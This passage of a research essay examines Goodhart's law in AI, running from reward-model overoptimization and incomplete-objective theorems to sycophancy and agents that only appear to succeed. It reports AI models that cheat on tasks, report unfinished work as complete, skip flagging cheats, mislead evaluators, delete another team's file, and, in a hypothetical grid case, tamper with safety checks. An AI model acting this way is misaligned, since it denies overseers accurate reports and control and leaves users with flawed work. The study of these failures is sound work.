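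The fall in the gold score suggests that the proxy's errors were not independent normal noise, because with such noise the gold score would have risen whenever the proxy score did. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart, in which optimization produces answers unlike the ones the proxy learned from, such as extremely long ones. They did not expect their models to be capable of adversarial strategies, and they warned that the formulas might not hold for models that are. The design also leaves out any difference between what human raters choose and what people want, since it treats the gold model as correct by definition.

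### What later experiments added

The same pattern has appeared in many other setups. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the rise and fall as remarkably consistent across training methods and model sizes.

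More recent work has tried to locate the peak. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the gold-model design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and asked how much optimization a given amount of preference data can support. They found that the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log *C*, *K*)

where *C* is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and *K* is the allowed KL divergence. Until *K* reaches about log *C*, more optimization helps. Beyond that, the data can't tell the optimizer which answers are really better, and it risks overoptimizing.

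Because of the logarithm, the achievable gain grows slowly as comparisons are added. Taken literally, the formula means that 500 times as many comparisons, the range they tested, raises the achievable gain by only about 40%. Doubling the gain that 1,000 comparisons allow would take a trillion comparisons. The square-root-logarithmic curve fitted the results of their main experiment very closely (R² = 0.992), although a plain logarithm did nearly as well (0.990). Their theory assumes normally distributed quality, so the good fit is a further hint that reward models of this kind have fairly light tails.

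Better graders also move the peak. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), which covers reward models that write out their judgments, larger judges and larger language models were both associated with higher true scores. The comparison has only 16 configurations, too few to establish a general law. In *Chasing the Tail* (2025), Zhang, Wang and colleagues traced overoptimization to the reward model's inability to tell excellent answers from merely great ones. Rubrics written to separate such answers reduced overoptimization substantially. But *CARE* (2026) describes models that exploit loopholes in a rubric's items or develop new tricks that no item covers.

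These experiments give good evidence that overoptimization is real and that better measures postpone it. In all the gold-model studies, though, the researchers could see the true score, so they knew when to stop.

### How bad the extremal case could get

None of these experiments involved an optimizer powerful enough to do much damage. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) analyzes such an optimizer, an agent that maximizes a fixed proxy for how good an outcome is and knows its environment well enough to bring about very unusual outcomes. The paper assumes that most possible outcomes are far worse than the present state. Random policies and incompetent agents are safe in this model because they don't accomplish anything.

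Marklund and colleagues' main theorem gives a lower limit on how much information about people's preferences the proxy must contain for the agent to be safe. The limit grows as individual outcomes become harder to attain, because the proxy has to identify good alternatives for every case where the first choice is out of reach. In their example, a coding agent runs a power grid and earns rewards for few outages and for passing simulated safety tests. It loosens the thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, then alters the simulator so that it still passes the tests. The designers could forbid both tricks once they knew of them, but Marklund and colleagues argue that there are too many to list in advance.

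The theorem assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of another. A relaxed version lets similar outcomes share a value, but a model that has read most of what people have written can presumably generalize much further. The theorem also applies to an objective that nobody revises. It is best read as an account of what could make extreme optimization dangerous, and it gives no probability that real systems will meet its conditions.

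They also prove a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. Under a mild condition, optimizing even a proxy with very little information about people's preferences can improve on the starting point if the optimization is weak enough. This agrees with the rising part of Gao and colleagues' curves.

### From wasted effort to drift

Regressional Goodhart gives little support to Christiano's story. If a government funds the programs with the best figures, many of them will do worse than expected, but with ordinary noise the government will still do better than by choosing at random. More optimization will improve results further, though by less than the figures suggest. If the noise is heavy-tailed, most of the effort may be wasted, but that waste doesn't push a society in any particular direction.

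Extremal Goodhart can make things worse in absolute terms, and stronger optimizers reach the harmful range sooner. It would also explain why people welcome the process at first, while they are still on the rising part of the curve. But it produces a lasting decline only if people keep optimizing past the peak. The video company could survey its heaviest users, find them miserable and change course. That is harder when the proxy is people's own impression, as in much of Christiano's story, because the impression may keep improving after the peak.

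A single causal failure may only waste effort, as when a department spends money on a longer form. The more serious effect is that the count no longer tracks crime, which can hide other failures, including extremal ones that people would otherwise have corrected.

The adversarial mechanism fits Christiano's story best. Lobbyists, companies and officials who benefit from a distorted measure will look for new distortions when someone removes the old ones, and they push toward outcomes that suit them. Much of what Christiano describes works this way, including manipulating consumers, capturing regulators and suppressing complaints. People and organizations can supply the opposing goals and use AI to pursue them. Gao and colleagues' reward-model experiments provide the least evidence about this mechanism, because their models were too weak to show it.

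## What happens when an objective leaves out things people value

An optimizer can do serious harm simply because its objective leaves out something people value, even if nobody games its measures and the measures contain no errors. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) contrasts two tasks. A mathematician wants a valid proof, and a proof checker tests for exactly that. But nobody knows how to fully express "drive safely and comfortably", so a developer might train a self-driving car to imitate human drivers. Closer imitation isn't always better driving, so this approach can go wrong even if the car doesn't deceive anyone.

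The computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014) that a system whose objective depends on only some of the variables it can affect will often set the others to extreme values. If people care about one of those variables, they may hate the result. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this problem and proves conditions under which it occurs.

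### A model of an incomplete objective

The paper's example is a service that recommends content. Its designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Ad revenue is easy to measure and community well-being is extremely hard to measure, so they give the system a proxy objective that includes only ad revenue and engagement quality.

In the general model, people care about L attributes, but the proxy depends on only J of them. A state of the world is a list *s* = (*s*₁, …, *s*_L) with a value for each attribute. People's utility U(*s*) rises with every attribute. Resources are limited, so a state is feasible only if C(*s*) ≤ 0, where C also rises with every attribute. Each attribute *i* has a minimum value *b*ᵢ. The proxy rises with each of its J attributes, and its definition never changes. An AI system, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call the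 robot, starts from some feasible state and keeps raising the proxy toward its highest possible value.

Theorem 1 is about the attributes that the proxy leaves out. If the process converges to a state *s*\*, then

*s*\*ₖ = *b*ₖ for every unmentioned attribute *k*

so all of them end up at their floors. Suppose one were still above its floor. The robot could lower it a little and spend the resources this frees on an attribute in the proxy. That would raise the proxy, so the robot can't have reached the maximum yet. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell observe that the final state may not even be suboptimal. People might care little about the neglected attributes, for example.

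Theorem 2 gives the condition under which the loss can be as large as one likes. It concerns the set of states with

C(*s*) ≤ 0 and U(*s*) ≥ *u*

which are the feasible states that people value at *u* or more. This set is compact for every *u* if and only if the following holds: for every *u*, every incomplete proxy and every unmentioned attribute *k*, there is a number B such that utility ends up at or below *u* whenever *b*ₖ < B. Compact means that the set includes its own boundary and doesn't stretch to infinity in any direction. Roughly, anyone who changes the world too much in any direction reaches a state that is either infeasible or worse than *u*.

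Compactness leads to large losses because it guarantees a highest proxy score among the feasible states with utility of at least *u*. If *u* is low enough, the robot can beat that score by taking a little more from the neglected attribute. Every state with a higher score has utility below *u*, so a robot that keeps raising the proxy must end up in one of those states. Without compactness, some attribute can go to infinity while utility stays acceptable. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use this to construct an incomplete proxy that a robot can maximize without lasting harm.

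They also define the sensitivity of an attribute as

(∂U/∂*s*ᵢ) / (∂C/∂*s*ᵢ)

which is roughly how much utility people gain from a little more of the resource when it goes to attribute *i*. If utility and cost are both sums of separate terms for each attribute, the marginal cost of an attribute never gets close to zero, and each sensitivity declines to zero as its attribute grows, then the compactness condition holds. The proofs assume that nobody intervenes, and the same paper shows that updating the proxy or limiting the robot's impact can prevent the loss in theory.

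### Two goods and one measure

Suppose a school has two hours a day to divide between teaching tested skills and fostering curiosity. Reaching level *x* of tested skills takes *e*ˣ hours and reaching level *y* of curiosity takes *e*ʸ hours, so the constraint is *e*ˣ + *e*ʸ ≤ 2. Utility is U = *x* + *y*, and the proxy is *x*. Each level is the logarithm of the time spent on it, so extra time adds less and less utility.

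| Time on tested skills | Time on curiosity | *x* | *y* | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 minutes | 98 minutes | −1 | 0.49 | −0.51 |
| 60 minutes | 60 minutes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 98 minutes | 22 minutes | 0.49 | −1 | −0.51 |
| 117 minutes | 3 minutes | 0.67 | −3 | −2.33 |
| almost 120 minutes | 0.16 seconds | 0.69 | −10 | −9.31 |

The school starts in the top row and moves down the table as it optimizes *x*. At first this helps, because tested skills have a higher sensitivity than curiosity. An extra minute spent on them is worth more than four times as much as one spent on curiosity. Utility peaks at an hour each, where the sensitivities are equal. By the time curiosity is down to three minutes, an extra minute of it would be worth 39 times as much as another minute of test preparation, but it would lower the proxy.

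*x* never exceeds 0.69, however hard the school optimizes. The last step in the table raises *x* by only 0.025 and lowers utility by almost 7 points.

### Which goods are at risk

Utility falls without limit in this example because *y* has no floor. The school can't spend less than zero minutes on curiosity, but the logarithm turns zero minutes into an infinite loss. Most of the loss in the table comes from cutting that time from three minutes to a sixth of a second, and it's hard to believe that so small a cut would do most of the harm to real pupils. If the school had to spend at least 30 minutes a day on curiosity, maximizing *x* would give a utility of −0.29, which is higher than at the start.

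The recommendation example is much milder. Utility there is the sum of the four attributes, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The best state has 5 of each, for a total of 20. If the proxy is the sum of ad revenue and engagement quality, it is highest with about 7.07 of each and none of the other two, for a total of 14.1. Neglecting diversity and well-being completely therefore leaves utility about 30% below the best achievable. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell present this as a case of Theorem 2, and in their simulation utility ends up below its starting level for every pair of attributes in the proxy. But the loss has a limit, because the theorem requires a constraint function that keeps falling as attributes drop below zero, and the sum of squares rises instead.

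The harm therefore depends largely on how bad life is when the neglected goods fall to their lowest possible level. Most people could live with recommendations that lack diversity. In Christiano's story, the neglected goods include people's understanding of their society and their real control over resources. Neither can fall below zero, but having no understanding or no control would be terrible.

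Laws can set a higher minimum, such as a safety standard or a limit on pollution. Measuring what the law protects well enough to enforce a minimum is often easier than measuring it well enough to optimize it. An inspector can tell that a school has stopped teaching music, for example, without being able to rank schools by how curious their students are. A legal minimum also has to withstand pressure from the organizations it constrains, and Christiano expects corporations to capture their regulators.

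The model also assumes that the goods always compete for resources. This assumption fits viewers' attention and teachers' time well, but other goods support each other, at least up to a point. A company needs reasonably healthy workers and customers who trust it, so a company that maximizes profit will preserve some health and trust even if its objective doesn't include them. It will preserve only as much as is profitable, which may be less than people want but isn't necessarily the minimum possible.

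Growth in total resources can make up for a neglected good's smaller share. If an economy doubles in size and the share it spends on the good falls from 50% to 30%, people still get 20% more of it. This fits Christiano's expectation that people really will get richer for a while. But growth doesn't help in the long run if the optimizer keeps cutting the share.

Finally, the optimizer has to push its objective as far as it can. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, a post on the Alignment Forum, questions Russell's claim on this point. Extreme values are likely if a system maximizes some of its variables, but this is less obvious if it only has to bring them to plausible levels. A school that is content with good scores wouldn't bother to take the last three minutes from curiosity. But those three minutes are 2.5% of the time available, and a company in a very competitive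 market might be unable to pass up a saving of that size.

### Weak incentives for work that is hard to measure

Employers have long faced a version of this problem. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, the economists Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) asked why so many employers pay fixed wages even when they have good measures of performance. One of their examples is the dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to stop teaching curiosity, creative thinking and good writing and drill the basic skills on the test instead.

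In the model, a teacher divides effort between basic skills, which the test measures with some noise, and higher-order thinking, which nobody can measure. The school pays a fixed wage plus a bonus of α for each unit of measured performance. If teachers would do some of both anyway, the best bonus is

α = (B₁ − B₂*c*₁₂/*c*₂₂) / (1 + *r*σ²(*c*₁₁ − *c*₁₂²/*c*₂₂))

Here B₁ and B₂ are the values of a little more effort on basic skills and on higher-order thinking. The terms *c*₁₁ and *c*₂₂ describe how quickly each kind of effort becomes more burdensome, and *c*₁₂ describes the burden that effort on one adds to the other. The teacher's aversion to risk is *r*, and σ² is the noise in the test.

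With a perfect test (σ² = 0) and no interaction between the tasks (*c*₁₂ = 0), the best bonus is B₁, the full value of the measured work. If the tasks are equally valuable and *c*₁₂ is half of *c*₂₂, the best bonus is half of B₁, even though the test is perfect. If teaching one subject makes the other easier, *c*₁₂ is negative and a larger bonus is best. This case is similar to a company looking after its workers because doing so is profitable.

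In some cases any bonus is harmful. Holmstrom and Milgrom consider a homeowner who can measure whether a contractor finishes on time but not whether the contractor is courteous and careful. They assume that the job is worthless without care and that the contractor finds an hour of effort equally burdensome on either task. A bonus for punctuality would then draw all effort away from care, so the homeowner should pay a fixed price. They also assume that the contractor will do a certain amount of work without any incentive and is willing to divide it as the homeowner wishes.

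The theory fits some facts about pay. Holmstrom and Milgrom report that fast-food chains such as McDonald's and Burger King let franchisees keep at least 90% of sales, while the managers of very similar company-owned restaurants typically got no bonus for sales or profit. An employed manager with a large bonus might neglect the restaurant's long-term value, which a franchisee has a reason to protect because they benefit from it.

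Holmström's Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), lists BP's oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico among the cases where incentives went wrong. BP had encouraged its exploration arm to be more aggressive, which Holmström thinks probably contributed to the accident. Successful exploration is easy to measure, but it is hard to monitor whether people follow every safety rule, and a short delay in repairing a backup system seems to carry little risk. Instead of weakening incentives, Holmström says, an employer can give the measurable tasks to one person and the rest to another. The first person can then earn a large bonus without neglecting other work.

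*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) applies the multitask model to AI agents. It assumes that an agent's behavior depends partly on its evaluation and partly on what its principal values, with weights λ and 1 − λ. Under these assumptions, the agent puts too little effort into any aspect of quality that the evaluation misses, whatever training method the developers use. This neglect can be partial. For example, if two aspects are equally valuable, the evaluation covers only one, λ is one half, and each aspect's value grows with the square root of effort, the agent puts 20% of its effort into the unevaluated aspect instead of 50%. The principal then loses only about 5% of the achievable value. Much larger losses require a λ close to 1 or an aspect that is disastrous to neglect.

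Wang and Huang expect the problem to grow as agents use more tools, because each pair of tools can interact in ways that need checking. Ten tools make 45 pairs, and 100 tools make 4,950. If spending on evaluation grows more slowly than the number of pairs, the share of interactions that developers check falls toward zero. But that share doesn't measure how much the unchecked interactions matter, and a grader who judges the finished work may check many interactions at once.

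Training an AI model less heavily on the score is roughly like paying a worker a fixed wage. The model's behavior would depend more on what it learned from human writing, much as a contractor paid a fixed price relies on professional habits.

### When maximizing a proxy makes things worse

In *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), the philosopher Sven Neth argues that compactness is the wrong condition for predicting harm. In his example, two goods, *x* and *y*, can't fall below zero and must satisfy 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. Utility is again *x* + *y*, and the proxy is *x*. Maximizing the proxy leads to *x* ≈ 4.25 and *y* = 0. Utility then falls from 6 to about 4.25 for people who started with 3 of each good, but rises from 4 to about 4.25 for people who started with 2 of each. The example satisfies compactness in both cases, so compactness doesn't predict which group is harmed.

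Compactness also excludes cases it should cover. It can't hold if there is a limit to how bad things can get, but a proxy can still do harm then.

Neth proposes two conditions instead. Minimal Balance holds if, in every state that is best for people, at least one unmentioned attribute is above its floor. Maximizing the proxy pushes all of these attributes to their floors, so it cannot reach a best state. Actual Balance is a stronger condition. It holds if some unmentioned attribute is above its floor today and every feasible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than today. Maximizing the proxy then eventually leaves people worse off than if they had done nothing. In Neth's example, Minimal Balance holds from both starting points, but Actual Balance holds only for the people who started with 3 of each.

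These conditions also assume less about value. Actual Balance requires only a ranking of states from better to worse, whereas compactness depends on the numerical value assigned to each state.

Actual Balance seems plausible for much of what Christiano worries about. People today have some understanding of politics and some influence over it, and most would probably reject a society in which they had neither, however rich it was. But the condition concerns only the end of the process, and Neth stresses that his long-run results don't show how fast the harm would arrive, which would depend on the route the optimizer takes. He also accepts that using a proxy can be worthwhile in the short run, and that the effort of finding out what people really value may outweigh what is lost by using the proxy.

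Neth argues that a proxy can do harm even if there is a limit to how bad things can get. The catastrophe theorem of Marklund and colleagues supports this, since it assumes that every outcome has a value between −1 and 1. They call a result catastrophic if it falls below a threshold set between what an untrained policy achieves and what a superintelligent system achieves by maximizing a random objective.

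A proxy can also include everything people value but weigh it wrongly. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) studies this case for a bounded set of feasible states. It proves that for every state in which no attribute can improve without another getting worse, some proxy of this kind leads the optimizer to that state. In the paper's example, a restaurant's AI agent has an objective that includes both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction, but it may still sacrifice satisfaction completely to serve more meals.

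In the school example, even a small weight on curiosity limits the damage. If the proxy values tested skills twice as much as curiosity, the school spends 80 minutes on skills and 40 on curiosity, and utility is −0.12, close to the best possible. Utility falls to −1.02 at nine to one and −3.23 at 99 to one. A rough measure of a neglected good can therefore be well worth including, as long as its weight isn't far too low. Cross and colleagues show that badly weighted proxies exist but don't estimate how often training would produce one.

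## Approval-seeking and the appearance of success in current AI models

Companies that train chatbots must decide how much weight to give users' approval. Approval is a reasonable proxy for usefulness, because people tend to like answers that help them. But they also like answers that agree with them, so a model can earn approval without being useful. Researchers call it sycophancy when a model tells users what pleases them at the expense of what is true or useful.

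### How ratings reward agreement

If raters prefer one answer to another with probability *p*, a reward model trained in the standard way gives the preferred answer a score that is higher by

log(*p* / (1 − *p*))

If two answers are equally good but raters pick the one that agrees with the user 56% of the time, that answer's score will be about 0.24 higher.

Training can turn this small difference into a large one. For the RLHF objective with its KL penalty, the optimal policy is

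π(*y*|*x*) ∝ π_ref(*y*|*x*) · exp(*r*(*x*, *y*)/β)

so the odds of the agreeing answer grow by a factor of exp(0.24/β). With β = 0.1, that factor is about 11. A model that started out agreeing half the time would end up agreeing 92% of the time, although raters only slightly preferred agreement. Real training usually stops short of this optimum, but it moves in the same direction.

Raters who can spot errors counteract this preference for agreement. Suppose the agreeing answer is false and the other is true. If raters who know this always choose the true answer, and the rest still choose the agreeing one 56% of the time, the false answer gets the higher score when fewer than about 11% of raters know the truth. Ratings should therefore be more reliable for questions that more raters can answer.

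The best-known early evidence comes from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), which tested five AI assistants of the time and found sycophancy in all of them. For example, the assistants praised a text more when the user claimed to like it, and they often gave up correct answers when the user questioned them. The paper also analyzed a set of human preference data and found that matching the user's views was one of the best predictors of which answer people chose. Both people and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one. But some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, which suggests that ratings weren't the only cause.

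### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually detailed account of a failure of this kind. The company trains ChatGPT on a weighted mix of reward signals, including correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers. In an update to GPT-4o, it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and also changed how the model used memory and fresh data.

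Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

Before launching the update, OpenAI ran its usual tests of math, coding, chat performance and personality, and the results generally looked good. A small number of users also tried the model and seemed to like it. None of the tests used to decide whether to launch a model measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but they had no measurement to confirm it. OpenAI launched the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

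OpenAI began rolling out the GPT‑4o update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI knew something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Users therefore had the sycophantic model for about five days at most. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

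The trial with users was a poor safeguard because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback that OpenAI had added to the reward. If a model has learned to win approval at the expense of usefulness, a test of approval will make it look better. The testers' impressions were less precise but didn't have this flaw.

In its first statement, which a user quoted on the company's forum in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. This fits Christiano's distinction, since a click arrives within seconds. The episode is less clear as evidence about causes, because OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment and its account includes no experiment that separates the effect of the thumbs signal from that of the other changes.

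The episode also ended quickly, partly because the flattery was blatant. A model that was only slightly too agreeable would have passed the same tests, and perhaps no one would have withdrawn it.

### Approval of wrong answers

Training on approval may make wrong answers harder to recognize. This is more worrying than flattery, which is easy to recognize once people look for it. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this possibility in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They used RLHF to train language models to answer questions about long texts and to write programs. People then had three to ten minutes to judge whether each answer was correct.

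RLHF made people more likely to approve of the models' answers but didn't make the answers more accurate. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points for the questions and 18 for the programs. After training, the models defended wrong answers with invented or selective evidence and more consistent arguments. They also wrote programs that were harder to read and contained mistakes that the evaluators' own simple tests tended to miss.

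Arguments that misled people earned a higher reward, so training made them more common, even though nobody had asked the models to mislead anyone. The models were small and are now very old, and people with more time or a good AI assistant would have caught more of the errors. But most users don't spend even three minutes checking an answer, so the time limit was fairly realistic.

### Persuasion at the expense of accuracy

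Christiano's first pair of goals was persuading someone and helping them find out what is true. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) came close to testing this pair directly. In three experiments with 76,977 people in the UK, 19 language models tried to change participants' minds on 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement before and after the conversation, and the researchers checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims the models made.

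The researchers tried several ways to make the models more persuasive. In one, they trained a reward model to predict which of several candidate replies would most persuade the participant, and the chatbot sent that reply. This closely resembles Christiano's second method for winning Bob's vote.

Such additional training made models up to 51% more persuasive, and changing their instructions made them up to 27% more persuasive. Both increased persuasiveness more than personalizing the arguments to the participant or using a larger model did. The most persuasive combination of methods moved attitudes by about 16 points on a 100-point scale.

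The methods that increased persuasion also tended to reduce accuracy. The most persuasive instruction was to give the participant a lot of facts and evidence. With one version of GPT-4o, this instruction lowered the share of accurate claims from 78% to 62%. If the number of claims also doubled from 10 to 20, a participant would hear about 12 accurate claims instead of 8, but also nearly 8 inaccurate ones instead of 2, and probably couldn't tell which were which.

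The models' inaccuracy may be a side effect of producing as many relevant claims as possible, rather than the reason they persuaded people. If so, accuracy suffered as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model predicts for something people value but the objective leaves out.

This supports Christiano's claim that persuasion is easy to optimize and that optimizing it can damage what people know. It doesn't show that machine learning is worse at helping people find the truth than at persuading them, because Hackenburg and colleagues didn't put similar effort into training models to help people find the truth. The participants had also agreed to a political conversation with a chatbot, and most voters would have little reason to sit through one.

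### Newer measurements of sycophancy

Recent evidence is at odds with the usual explanation for sycophancy, which is that it comes from training on human preferences. In *Don't Blame The Preferences* (November 2026), Yang, Zehr and colleagues used three benchmarks to measure sycophancy in three small open models after each stage of training. SycEval measures how often a model gives up a correct answer when the user objects. The Perez benchmark measures how often it agrees with an opinion the user has stated. ELEPHANT measures how often it validates people who ask for advice, avoids giving them direct guidance or accepts their assumptions.

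The table shows the average scores of the three models. Higher scores mean more sycophancy.

| Benchmark | After learning to predict text | After imitating example answers | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | 68% | 55% | 52% | 52% |
| Perez | 72% | 85% | 89% | 93% |
| ELEPHANT | 47% | 78% | 79% | 78% |

Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, and the average change was 0.3 percentage points. Training the models to imitate example answers had a much larger effect. It made the models more likely to validate users and share their opinions, but less likely to abandon a correct answer.

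This weakens sycophancy as an example of a proxy failing under optimization pressure. A model that flatters users because it imitates flattering text has copied a human habit rather than discovered a way to raise its score. But human approval may have shaped the examples too. OpenAI describes using example answers written by humans or existing models, and those models may already have learned to please raters. Yang and colleagues also studied models with at most 8 billion parameters and used fixed sets of preferences. They didn't test continued training on clicks from a company's own users, which OpenAI did.

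Whatever causes sycophancy, companies will find it harder to remove if users prefer it. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) tested GPT-5.4-mini under four conditions: no special instructions, instructions to put accuracy above agreement, and two sets of instructions to be sycophantic, one stronger than the other. When a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, the model was right 82% of the time with the accuracy instructions, 60% with no special instructions, and 9% with the more sycophantic instructions.

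In one study, 200 people each discussed political topics with one of these versions. In another, 198 people each got feedback from one of them on emails they had written. Participants rated the accurate version as less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, even though its instructions required it to be respectful. A company that competes for users on satisfaction would have a reason not to offer the accurate version.

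On the other hand, Naveed and Fain found no significant difference in ratings between the ordinary version and the two sycophantic ones. This is mildly encouraging because it suggests that approval doesn't keep rising as flattery increases. But each study had only about 50 people per version, so it could easily have missed differences of less than half a standard deviation. Naveed and Fain also found no significant differences in the quality of the final emails or in how often people changed their opinions, so users' preference did them little harm in these tasks, at least in the short run.

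Most tests of sycophancy use short conversations, which probably makes models look less sycophantic than they are. *Measuring LLM Sycophancy under Sustained Multi-Turn Pressure* (Huang, 2026) tested seven models, four of them commercial, in conversations of up to 25 turns with another model playing a stubborn, mistaken user. All seven gave in more often as the conversation went on, and emotional appeals were the tactic most closely associated with giving in.

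### Work that looks finished

AI agents now work for hours by themselves, and people often see only the final report, whereas a chatbot's user reads the whole answer. In April 2026, Greenblatt, of the AI safety organization Redwood Research, described what this can be like in *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*. The essay draws mainly on experience with two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6.

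On large tasks with vague specifications, Opus 4.5 fairly consistently left parts undone and then reported that it had finished. It usually skipped the harder parts, especially those nobody would immediately notice were missing. Its reports listed at length what it had done and barely mentioned what it hadn't. In one case, Greenblatt asked it to convert a program to a different way of running tasks. The model added new versions of most functions but left the program using the old ones. The existing tests still passed because the code they tested hadn't changed. In its report, the model described this as keeping the old versions for compatibility.

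Greenblatt also saw cheating, particularly from Opus 4.6 on very hard tasks that no program could grade cleanly. On some kinds of task, it cheated in well over half of the attempts. The agents rarely pointed this out, and neither did other agents that later worked on the same project. Once, Greenblatt had several agents try different approaches to raising a score and asked another agent to merge the results. One approach had scored high by blatantly cheating. The merging agent didn't clearly flag this, but confirmed it immediately when asked.

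Having a second AI model review the work helped, but the agents' reports sometimes convinced the reviewer that a task was complete when it wasn't. This occasionally happened even when Greenblatt had told the reviewer to look for exactly the kind of cheating that had occurred. Agents that launched their own reviewers sometimes gave them instructions that led to a milder review. Reviewers' ratings also had a surprisingly weak relationship to real progress, partly because runs in which agents cheated achieved less but looked better.

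Greenblatt uses the term apparent-success-seeking for a model's tendency to make its work look successful whether or not it is. The main cause, in Greenblatt's view, is how developers grade hard-to-check tasks during training. If a grader penalizes visible failures but misses omissions, a model scores higher by skipping a difficult part than by attempting it and failing. A grader that relies on the model's own report will also reward a flattering report. Greenblatt attributes most of the behavior to an assortment of habits that scored well in training, and doesn't think the models have a hidden plan.

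This explanation is plausible, but Greenblatt presents it as a guess and can't see how Anthropic trains its models. Some of the behavior may have simpler causes. Opus 4.5 often stopped just before it ran out of context (the limited amount of text a model can work with at once), so training may have taught it to finish before it hit that limit. An agent may also sincerely report success because it misunderstood the task.

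The essay also describes only one person's experience, which Greenblatt stresses was unusual. Most people don't run agents unsupervised on research problems near the limit of what the models can do, and those who work closely with an agent on ordinary programming probably see much less of this. Greenblatt had heard that OpenAI's coding agent oversold its work less. Both Claude models are now several generations old.

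### How often agents cheat on ordinary tasks

More systematic figures come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security start-up Gray Swan launched in December 2026. One of its benchmarks measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. Each score is the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged across 25 scenarios. The table combines scores from the tracker with others reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026).

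| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

According to Faisal, the benchmark counts three things as cheating: tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary the agent shouldn't cross. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

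The differences between developers are so large that cheating can't be an unavoidable result of training capable agents. The exact ranking is less certain. For example, Faisal gives a range of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, so the benchmark can't clearly distinguish it from several models ranked near it. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself but also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

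These low rates are compatible with Greenblatt's experience because the benchmark covers different behavior. Its designers had to know in advance what cheating would look like in each scenario. An agent that does two thirds of a vague research task and describes it as complete hasn't tampered with anything or crossed a boundary. Task difficulty also affects how often models cheat. Greenblatt cites Anthropic's own finding that Claude Mythos Preview, released in the spring of 2026, cheated on about 20% of impossible tasks even when clearly told not to.

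Cheating that is rare across all runs can also be common among the results people use, because selection can favor it. Greenblatt suspects that cheating becomes more common when several agents attempt a task and the best-looking attempt is chosen. If agents cheat in 4.1% of attempts, and a cheating attempt always looks best, the attempt chosen from ten will involve cheating 34% of the time. If they cheat in 0.8% of attempts, the figure is 8%. These calculations overstate the problem for most tasks, because cheating probably clusters in a few scenarios and many cheats don't look better than honest work.

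Agents also learn to cheat from each other. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents in total. The agents learned that any work that passed the visible tests would be accepted, and they could see their teammates' submissions. In the first round, before there were submissions to see, 33% of agents cheated, compared with 94% after they had seen a teammate's cheat accepted.

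Most agents copied the cheat even when it was labeled "rejected". Of the agents that had earlier seen a cheat accepted, 70% cheated again on new problems, compared with 32% of those that hadn't.

The instruction in these experiments encourages some cheating because it makes passing the tests sound like the whole job. An agent might reasonably conclude that its principal doesn't care about anything else, especially after seeing a cheat accepted, though this conclusion is harder to defend when the cheat was rejected. The setup isn't very artificial, since employers also often describe success in terms of tests and targets.

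### Pursuing a score or lacking a skill

A model may give a wrong answer or leave a task unfinished because it has learned to pursue a proxy, or because the task was too hard. To tell which, researchers can check whether the model had the necessary knowledge or skill and whether its errors tend to be ones that would raise its score.

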